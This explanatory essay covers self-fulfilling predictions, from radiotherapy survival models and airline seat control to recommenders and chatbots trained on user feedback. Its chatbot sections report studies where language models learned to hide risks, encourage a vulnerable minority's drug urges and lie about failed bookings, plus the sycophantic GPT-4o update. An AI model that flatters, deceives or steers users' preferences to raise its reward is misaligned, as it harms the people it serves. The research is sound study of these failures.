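A model can also rank people accurately by their likely outcome and still send the resource to the wrong ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical centre has been offering radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Patients with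 fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients who don't benefit from it.

For example, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months.

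Developers often judge such a model by its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor received a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the model comes into use. The model looks better because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

The manager's argument fails here because the patients the model predicts will live longest aren't the ones who gain most from radiotherapy. The centre needed to know how much longer radiotherapy would help each patient live, which the model doesn't predict.

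A calibration check would show an error at first, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the check doesn't show whether using the model harmed or helped patients. The hospital readmission model described earlier also looked wrong, because the follow-up care it prompted kept patients well.

The alarm also stops if the centre retrains the model on its new records. The model then predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy from them, and 20% survive. The retrained model is calibrated, has a higher AUC than the original and never needs to change.

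Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a more general result for a model that divides patients into two groups. If the model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated when doctors use it, then in each group either the treatment hasn't changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. The retrained model fits this description because the harmful change in treatment had already happened.

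"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" concludes that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong, because such a model can improve how a scarce treatment is allocated without changing survival. If a centre stops giving radiotherapy to patients whom it doesn't help, their survival stays the same, but they avoid the side effects and the machines are free for other patients.

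The researchers also calculated results for many combinations of treatment effects and group differences. They found harmful models with a rising AUC without making extreme assumptions, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These calculations don't measure how often hospitals make this mistake, but doctors do treat some patients with poor predictions less aggressively. The paper's example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients who are unlikely to do well.

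A good predicted outcome can be as misleading as a bad one. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that researchers hoped would identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay out of hospital. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because so many had survived in the past, but they had survived because hospitals often gave them intensive care. Treating them at home would have taken that care away. In this case the forecasts would have become inaccurate, but only after patients had been harmed.

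### Loops that run downwards

In the examples so far, the signal was at least an accurate count of something relevant. The *spiral-down effect* in airline seat control, which Kleywegt and colleagues analysed, shows what can happen when it isn't. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives a version of their model that can be worked out by hand.

A plane has 60 seats, and every flight attracts 50 customers. All of them would pay 400, but they pay 100 if cheap seats are left. The airline starts by holding back all 60 seats for the high fare. After each flight, it resets this number to the smallest one that would have covered high-fare sales on at least 75% of past flights. (The 75% comes from a standard rule: one minus the low fare divided by the high fare.)

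| Flight | Seats held back | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Ten seats are always empty, so high-fare sales keep falling ten short of the number of seats held back, and the airline treats the shortfall as weak demand. On a daily flight, revenue would drop by three-quarters in less than nine months. From flight 1,025 on, the airline forecasts no high-fare demand. That forecast is right every time, even though all 50 customers would still pay 400.

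The faulty assumption is that the signal counts what its name suggests. The airline's figure for high-fare demand counts the people who had to pay the high fare, rather than the people who were willing to. Airlines know that their records miss some customers, and *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) mentions methods for estimating demand from people who found no seat available. Those methods wouldn't help in Eijken's example, because the airline records all 50 customers but not what each of them would have paid.

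Accuracy is even less informative if the example has 60 customers instead of 50. The airline then sells exactly as many high-fare tickets as it holds back, so forecasts of 0, 20 and 60 are all accurate, while revenue ranges from 6,000 to 24,000. With 70 customers, the number held back rises until every seat sells for 400, provided the airline also counts customers who arrive after the plane is full. The same forecasting rule can therefore lead to the best policy or the worst, depending on how full the plane is.

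Shortages can cause a similar decline. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) studies companies that run generative AI models and have to decide how much computing capacity to provide. When capacity runs out, the operator learns only that demand exceeded capacity, not by how much. Chen and colleagues prove that if the operator leaves those periods out of its forecasts, the remaining periods understate average demand, and it will cut capacity even if it started at the right level.

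Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, and the operator starts with a capacity of 100. Demand averages 75 in the periods without a shortage, so the operator reduces capacity to 75. Now only periods with a demand of 50 have no shortage, so capacity falls to 50 and stays there. The forecast is then exactly right in every period the operator counts, but two-thirds of all periods end in a shortage. Mixing in older, complete records slows the fall but doesn't prevent it. If they have half the weight, capacity settles at 75, and shortages are just as frequent.

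It isn't clear how often real operators have this problem. In Chen and colleagues' test, which replayed recorded demand from Alibaba's servers, at least one widely known approach had the opposite problem: Autopilot, a rule-based scaling method developed at Google, provided too much capacity. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reports a spiral in simulated stock levels after items sell out, but calls it unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecasts. That safeguard is weaker if software places the orders and nobody checks them.

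### When a self-fulfilling forecast is the aim

A defender of the system can reply that forecasts are supposed to change what happens. Perdomo calls this influence "a feature, not a bug", since people predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. If a bus company forecasts 200 passengers, runs enough buses for them and gets 200 passengers, it may have done what the town wanted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' analysis includes medical cases like this. Suppose nobody had been receiving an effective but scarce treatment, and doctors began giving it to the patients with the best predicted outcomes. Those patients would live longer, nobody else would be worse off, and the AUC would rise, as it did in the radiotherapy example. Whether a rise in AUC accompanies benefit or harm depends on who was getting the treatment before.

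The reply is correct, but it is a different argument from the original one. The defence now rests on the effects of the forecasts, and the accuracy of the forecasts adds nothing to it. To judge the allocation, the manager would have to know what would have happened under a realistic alternative, whether the demand the system creates is worth having, and how much each group gains from one more unit of the resource.

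The right split between the two districts depends on what the signal counts. If it counts bus journeys, moving one unit of supply from B to A adds 0.5 journeys in A and loses 0.2 in B, so A should get even more than 62% if every journey is equally valuable. If it counts offences that police record only because they are present, the extra records in A are no reason to favour it, and equal baselines suggest equal shares. The forecasts are perfect in both cases, so they can't help the manager decide.

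A standard prediction model can give a badly wrong answer about who gains from a resource. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a heart-disease model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry for medication from "yes" to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at higher risk, not because stopping it would make her safer.

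They recommend that developers predict each patient's outcome under every treatment the doctor is considering, using methods designed to separate cause from correlation. These methods require either data on comparable patients who did and didn't get the treatment, or strong assumptions in place of that data. Many developers don't have such data. In a review of 58 studies of prediction models for patients on heart-lung machines, every study used only patients who had been put on the machine, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

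## Accidental influence and incentives to influence

PredPol can increase the crime recorded in a district by sending officers there, but its formula doesn't count that increase as a success. If a recommender is trained to maximise viewing over a year, and its suggestions turn casual viewers into devoted ones, the extra viewing raises its score and training reinforces those suggestions. Both systems change demand, but only the recommender can learn through training to change it more.

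*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced this distinction with the example of a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it predicts better, or because its recommendations make the audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The term covers both accidental changes and changes that raise the system's score. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own input data by making drivers brake.

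In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the training method would produce that behaviour more often than chance, given enough experience and a flexible enough model, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the trained system behaves that way. In the earlier warehouse example, predicting 180 was performatively optimal, so an incentive to move away from the stable prediction of 200 was present, but ordinary retraining kept it hidden.

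### A planner rewarded for utilisation

Suppose a leisure centre has 40 pool places and 60 gym places a week. Of its 100 regulars, 70 want to swim and 30 want to use the gym. The council scores the centre's booking software on utilisation, the share of places in use. If the software simply lists both activities, the pool fills, 30 swimmers miss out and half the gym places stay empty, so utilisation is 70%.

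The software can also promote the gym at the top of the app. Each week it does this, ten pool places go unsold because some swimmers never scroll down to them, but ten other swimmers switch to the gym from the following week onwards. Only 30 swimmers are willing to switch, so promotion beyond the third week persuades nobody else.

| Week | Want to swim, with promotion | Want the gym, with promotion | Places used, promotion in weeks 1–3 | Places used, no promotion |
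|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 onwards | 40 | 60 | 100 | 70 |

Promotion always results in ten fewer places being filled in the week it runs, so software trained on each week's utilisation alone would never learn to use it. But over four weeks, promotion fills 310 places instead of 280, so training on monthly totals would reward it.

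By week 4, the number of people who want to swim equals the pool's capacity. The 30 people who couldn't get a place were the council's best reason to build a second pool, and they no longer want to swim. Compared with no promotion, manufactured demand is 30 bookings a week for the gym and zero for the pool, where 40 people swim either way. The booking records therefore don't show the lost interest in swimming.

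Weekly training hides this incentive, but the council could reveal it without meaning to. Suppose it tries ten versions of the software at ten similar centres. All are trained only on weekly totals, but a bug makes one version promote the gym every week. After three months, the council adopts the version with the highest utilisation, which is the faulty one. Since week 4 it has filled 90 places a week (all 60 in the gym and 30 in the pool, because the promotion still means ten fewer are filled there), while the others have filled 70.

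### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny problems, which they call unit tests, to find out when training reveals this kind of incentive. In each, a learner fails if it takes a shortcut that worsens its performance now but improves it later.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction that doesn't influence the numbers is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes the first number's error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25.

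Ordinary training passed this test. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error on the latest data, which repeatedly moves the second prediction back towards zero. The benefit arrives one step later, and the calculation does not connect it to the prediction that caused it.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

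| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers its reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per move, while one that always defects loses 0.5. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour here. Ordinary training again produced this behaviour.

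They then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its earlier moves, so it tends to outscore one that has been defecting, and the outer loop copies it. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although the rewards and the inner training had not changed. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner by chance, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

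Some agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated even when selection took place after every move, so a longer view can't fully explain their cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also plays a part. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, which makes cooperation look more profitable than it is. They found the same mistake without any outer loop in *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The agent ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it an artificial first memory and a fixed starting position, so the result shows only that such failures are possible.

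### Context swapping and a simulated news site

Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. In the leisure-centre example, the faulty version would move to another centre every week and leave its extra gym users to another version. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

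It did not work in a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender chose the top article for each visitor. Seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to come back. Any recommender would therefore change this audience, so the simulation tested whether an outer loop would make the change larger.

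The researchers ran groups of 20 recommenders with and without an outer loop that selected for accurate predictions of clicks. With the outer loop, accuracy improved sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. When compared at the same level of accuracy, groups with the outer loop showed more change than those without it above 60% accuracy, and less below.

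This is weaker evidence than the unit tests. Selection also spreads good predictors quickly, and a good predictor puts appealing articles at the top, which changes the audience even without an incentive to do so. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy only partly controls for this effect. The pattern also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests.

Context swapping made no clear difference to the size of the shift and mostly hampered learning in the runs without an outer loop. The copies of the site began with identical readers but diverged, so a recommender moved to another copy had to serve people with different tastes. A company that rotated its software between cities might well have the same problem.

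### How far ahead training looks

The leisure centre and the unit tests suggest that training systems only on immediate results is an easy precaution. This helps when influence lowers the reward at first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who hates the first conspiracy video he sees (a reward of −100) but becomes a convert and values each later one at +100. Showing him the videos raises the recommender's total score only if that score covers at least three steps. A longer horizon also allows kinds of influence that take many steps to carry out.

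Other kinds of influence bring an immediate reward but do harm later. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces users' trust in the site, so a recommender trained on immediate clicks keeps using it, while one trained with a longer horizon could learn to stop. According to the same paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Some incentives to influence people remain with either a short or a long horizon.

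A company also sets a horizon when it decides which versions of its product to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training rewards one reply at a time, mainly according to the preferences of paid annotators. Meta then gives the new version to a random group of users for seven days and compares their engagement with that of a control group. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users used the product.

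This has the same structure as the failed unit tests, because training looks one reply ahead but versions are selected on their results over a week. The selection pressure is much weaker, though, because Meta compared a handful of versions, whereas the unit tests used up to 1,000 learners and repeated automatic copying. If Meta also draws new groups of users for each test, any lasting change an earlier version made in users is spread across both groups, much as in context swapping. Influence that improves a version's results within the week would still count in its favour. Nie and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbots changed what users wanted.

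Some recommenders are trained directly on longer-run goals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses rewards for deeper sessions and for "use-case adoption beyond a user's established interests", and reports gains in engagement and retention in experiments. These rewards deliberately create an incentive to broaden people's interests, but the gains could come from finding latent demand, creating new tastes or both.

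*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained on users' reactions. This training raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% when a separate model scored the recommendations. The report argues that real feedback reduces the risk of the system gaming its reward, because the feedback directly reflects what users prefer. Real feedback does reduce the risk of the system exploiting errors in a scoring model, but it doesn't help if the recommendations change users' preferences or if users react well to things that are bad for them.

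### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbots don't allocate resources, but companies train them on similar signals, and a chatbot's replies show what it has learned more clearly than a list of recommended videos does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

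One of their settings contains a clear incentive to influence. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks the chatbot for advice. Users who go ahead have a good time and give higher ratings later in the conversation. The model responded to this incentive in training by learning to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. However, the researchers had built the incentive into the simulation, and they call this setting unrealistic.

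In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging those urges. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving the others sensible advice. Each conversation lasted a single exchange, so the model exploited an existing weakness and could not benefit from creating one.

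The remedies tested only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking customers out of booking. Training over conversations of up to ten steps didn't cause significantly more harm than training over one or two, but the training was unstable, so this is poor evidence that long horizons are safe.

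Tests with real users have found milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. In a live experiment, the version with the strongest reward received 28% more "Love" reactions, but its tone became bubblier and it scored worse on helpfulness. Making this reward too strong produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. These sign-offs increase the number of reactions without necessarily changing what users want.

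In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in its trial liked it. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

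Selection over a longer period may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, says that a candidate version called HH won OpenAI's trials because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned against releasing it.

None of these studies shows that a deployed allocator has acted on an incentive to change what people want. The sleep campaign on the Chinese video platform had lasting effects, but Luo and colleagues attribute them to the recommender adapting to new data, which requires no reward for changing anyone. In the closest case, the GPT-4o episode, a deployed system won approval in a way its makers didn't intend, but the episode doesn't show that users' preferences changed or that training favoured flattery because it would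 change them. To establish that, a company would have to train two otherwise identical systems, reward only one for long-run results, and measure users' preferences outside the product. Few people outside these companies could run such a test, so the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring.

### Penalties and the missing baseline

Another approach is to let a system look far ahead but penalise it for changing people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users into the more predictable regions. The penalised versions were also rewarded for choosing items that would have suited the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would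 have developed with random recommendations.

| Training | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved people furthest. The short-horizon one moved them in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to both baselines, but its engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-horizon recommender. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies would see it that way.

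A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and used it to simulate users. A recommender trained with the penalty on those simulated users did almost as well when judged by the true preferences. However, the method assumes that the company knows roughly how preferences lead to choices. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, so it tests the penalty without showing how often one is needed.

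Choosing the baseline is harder. If the penalty measures change from a person's initial preferences, everything the person learns counts as damage. A baseline of random recommendations allows people to change, but random recommendations also influence them. If half of a site's videos are about football, about half of a random feed will be too. Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead compare each system with one that does nothing, but concede that "nothing" can be hard to define in practice.

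People also sometimes want to be influenced, and may use a tutor or a therapy chatbot for that reason. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against either her earlier request or her later one.

The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count and finds a serious flaw in each. Serving a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob was already a convert when the system arrived, the system would work to keep him one. Serving final preferences rewards the system for persuading people by any available means. The most cautious rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that standard.

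Krueger and colleagues' approach of hiding the incentive avoids some of this. A system that isn't rewarded for changing people isn't rewarded for keeping them the same either, so people remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. But hiding the incentive does not address accidental influence, and somebody still has to choose a baseline to decide whether that influence is harmful.

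The 30 people at the leisure centre who switched to the gym may be perfectly content. They are arguably better off than if the app had only listed both activities, because 30 swimmers would then have missed out every week. But if the council had noticed the queue and built a second pool, these people could have swum as they originally wanted.

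## How to measure manufactured demand

Manufactured demand is the recorded demand signal minus baseline demand, which an organisation can't observe directly and has to estimate. For example, a leisure centre that promotes the gym to its members can't observe what those same members would have booked that week without the promotion.

### Why ordinary records are not enough

Suppose a bike-share operator's van delivers 200 bikes a week to a station, and the operator records 200 trips from it. Riders also leave bikes there, so people would make some trips even without the van. If the stated alternative is to send no van, the records are consistent with each row of this table:

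| Trips with no deliveries | Trips added per bike delivered | Trips with 200 bikes delivered | Manufactured demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 200 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |

The forecast of 200 comes true in every row. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a stable model's own data do not refute it. A rise in trips is just as ambiguous. If trips climb to 240, a new office block may have opened nearby, or the operator may have started delivering 280 bikes to a station like the one in the last row.

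Comparing bike-share stations may not show how much demand the software created. If the software always sends more bikes to stations near railways, an analyst can't tell whether those stations are busy because of the trains or the bikes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that more data doesn't solve this problem. When a fixed formula computes the prediction from the inputs, an analyst generally can't use the records to separate the prediction's effect from the effect of the inputs.

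They identify three exceptions. The predictions may contain some randomness. They may come in steps, as when the van carries bikes in batches of 50, so that a forecast of 124 brings 100 bikes and a forecast of 126 brings 150. Or the model may be much more irregular than the real pattern of demand, so its quirks work a little like random variation. An operator can use these exceptions only if it stored each prediction alongside the outcome, rather than the trips alone.

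Ignoring the effect of predictions also makes a new model look better in testing than it will be in use. If feedback strength is 0.5 and the new model's forecasts differ from the old ones by 20, outcomes will shift by 10, so even if the new model fitted the old data perfectly, its forecasts will be wrong by 10.

### Five ways to estimate the baseline

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
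|---|---|---|
| Vary the allocation at random | Permission to treat similar cases differently | Slow effects and the effects of much larger changes |
| Leave matched places unchanged | Places that would have followed the same trend | Unrecorded differences and demand that moves between places |
| Compute scores without acting on them | A reason for not acting that is unrelated to demand | Effects that spread to cases nobody acted on |
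| Use a signal the allocator can't affect | A survey or another independent count | Small areas and quick changes |
| Keep a long-term holdout group | Years of patience and separate training data | The behaviour of people who drop out |

Randomly varying deliveries usually gives the clearest answer. The operator could toss a coin for each of 100 similar stations and deliver 220 bikes for heads and 200 for tails. If the first group averages 210 trips and the second 200, the 20 extra bikes brought 10 extra trips, and feedback strength is 0.5. Good weather might add 30 trips at every station, but the difference between the groups would still be 10.

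To estimate manufactured demand from this result, the operator would multiply 0.5 by the 200 bikes delivered, which gives 100 trips. This assumes that the first bike adds as many trips as the two-hundredth. The first probably adds more, since it arrives when the station is emptiest. A small experiment therefore measures feedback well only near the current allocation. To find out what would happen without the van, the operator would have to stop van deliveries to some stations.

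The supply of bikes is also limited, so the extra bikes may come from the comparison stations. If that leaves those stations with 180 bikes each, the gap is 40 bikes and 20 trips, and an analyst who still divides by 20 bikes will estimate a feedback strength of 1 instead of 0.5. The extra bikes should come from a depot or from stations outside the experiment.

*Matched places* are useful when the allocation has already happened, as with the British road schemes. Apart from a bad match, the main danger is that demand moves from one place to the other. If five riders switch from an unserved station to a served one, the gap between the two grows by ten trips, even though the total number of trips hasn't changed.

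*Scores computed but not acted on* make matching easier, because the same software picks both the cases that were acted on and those that weren't. The undelivered patrol maps that Jabri used are an example. But the reason nobody acted matters, because if a commander ignored some map squares that seemed quiet, those squares would be a misleading baseline.

*An independent signal*, such as a survey of crime victims, is good at detecting changes in recording that look like changes in demand. If police records of assault double in a district while the survey stays level, the police are probably recording a larger share of the assaults that occur. An independent signal is less useful when the allocator changes what people do. A household travel survey includes the extra trips that a wider road attracts, so it can't separate them from trips people would have made anyway.

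*Holdout groups* are groups that an organisation leaves on the old system, or on no system, for a long time. They are the best way to detect slow changes, such as people developing new tastes or moving house. They don't work if the old system keeps learning from everyone else.

### Why a standard A/B test can fail

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives some users a new feature (the treated group) but not others (the control group), and compares the two. This assumes that what happens to the treated users doesn't affect the control users. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, explains that retraining breaks this assumption because the platform trains its model on clicks from both groups, then uses that model to choose recommendations for both.

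Suppose a video site tests a feature that promotes recent videos. Users watch 50 minutes of recent videos a week, plus half of whatever the model predicts (because a higher prediction earns a better position), plus 20 minutes if they have the feature. Retraining sets the prediction to the average in the training data. Once viewing settles, the results are:

| Who has the feature | Minutes watched with it | Minutes watched without it |
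|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 |
| Everybody | 140 | – |
| Half of users, one shared model | 130 | 110 |
| Half of users, a separate model for each group | 140 | 100 |

Launching the feature adds 40 minutes of viewing, but the standard test measures only the 20 that the feature adds directly. It misses the 20 that retraining adds, because the shared model raises viewing by the same amount in both groups. A company therefore can't use this test to measure its feedback loop.

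Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this *symbiosis bias* and found signs of it on a recommender used by millions of people. The test promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. Among the control countries, viewing of recent content rose most where people's tastes overlapped most with those in treated countries, as one would expect if the model was applying what it learned in treated countries to the control countries. They acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof. In their simulations, the bias sometimes exaggerated an algorithm's take-up rate nearly tenfold.

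Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win. Suppose version A always shows the videos with the best record, while version B spends some of its slots trying out new ones. Videos go stale, so the site needs a steady supply of discoveries. Trying new videos costs B's users half a minute of viewing per visit, but both versions benefit from what B finds:

| Share of users on A | Minutes per visit, A | Minutes per visit, B | Site average |
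|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 100% | 5.0 | – | 5.0 |

Version A wins the test by half a minute, but launching it lowers the site's average by two and a half minutes. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this reversal happens in a standard model of recommendation when the worse algorithm explores too little. If it explores too much, the better algorithm still wins the test. They also propose raising the apparent winner's share of users in stages as a simple check. If the site's average falls as the share rises, as it does in the last column, the worse version probably won the test. The check could mislead if demand falls for some other reason during the rollout.

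Several methods reduce the bias, but all have drawbacks. Training each group's model only on that group's data removes the leak, but each model then learns from less data, which hurts a small group's model most. One remedy is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users to the same group keeps most of the leak out if the clusters rarely share interests, but the results are less precise. A company can also split the videos as well as the users. This worked best in Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, but it gives each user a smaller catalogue. Finally, the whole site can alternate between versions, but Li and colleagues point out that a customer may see a product under one version and buy it under the next.

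Si keeps the pooled data but reweights them. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and long videos make up 60% of the treated group's viewing and 40% of the control group's. The pool is then 50% long videos, which matches neither group. To train the control group's model, Si gives each long video a weight of 0.8 and each short one a weight of 1.2, which brings the share of long videos to 40%. The weights come from a second model that predicts which group each data point belongs to, so the correction is only as accurate as those predictions.

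### Estimating feedback from two retraining steps

In the earlier two-district example, the ratio between successive increases gave the feedback strength. Hardt uses the same ratio to recover baseline demand as well, from three successive forecasts and without a control group. With forecasts of 100, 150 and 175, the steps are 50 and 25, so feedback strength is 0.5. Baseline demand is what remains of the second forecast after removing the effect of the first:

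150 − 0.5 × 100 = 100

The analyst can then work out where the loop will settle, here at 200, without waiting for it to get there.

The method fails if anything else changes between rounds. In this table, the first two forecasts are still 100 and 150, but in three of the rows something changes before the third:

| Change before the third forecast | Third forecast | Estimated feedback | True feedback | Estimated baseline | True baseline |
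|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Baseline rises by 10 | 185 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| Baseline falls by 10 | 165 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 120 | 90 |
| Feedback rises by 0.1 | 190 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 70 | 100 |

When the baseline rises, its estimate falls because the method attributes the outside growth to the loop. The error in feedback strength is the change in the baseline divided by the first step, here 10/50 = 0.2. Steps shrink as a loop settles, so the same change causes a larger error if measurement starts later. With a first step of 12.5, the error would be 0.8.

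A fourth forecast can be used to check the estimate. In the second row it would be 110 + 0.5 × 185 = 202.5, a step of 17.5 after one of 35. That gives a feedback strength of 0.5 rather than the earlier 0.7, a sign that something else changed between forecasts. Demand for most things changes from week to week, so the two-step estimate is probably best as a quick first look, or for systems that retrain so often that little else can change between forecasts.

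### Performative power

The methods so far measure the effect of an allocation that an organisation has chosen. A regulator may instead want to know how large an effect the organisation could have if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a measure of this in *Performative Power*. For each algorithm the organisation could switch to, they consider how much the switch would change each person's data, averaged across people. *Performative power* is the largest of these averages.

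Unlike manufactured demand, this measure uses the most influential alternative as the comparison, rather than one the analyst has stated, and it counts increases and decreases alike. If a new ranking makes one person watch two more hours of chess and another watch two fewer, total demand for chess is unchanged, but the average change per person is two hours.

Nobody can test every possible algorithm, but performative power is a maximum over all of them, so the effect of any single change the operator could make is a lower bound on it. One convenient change is to swap the top two items on everyone's page. If the item that started at the top loses some share of its clicks, the operator has at least that much power over what people click on.

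Hardt and colleagues apply this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared ads that narrowly won the top slot with ads that narrowly missed it. Ads gained 0.0048 clicks per impression from being in the top slot, or about five clicks per thousand appearances. Ads in the second slot averaged 0.0233 clicks per impression, so the gain was about 21%.

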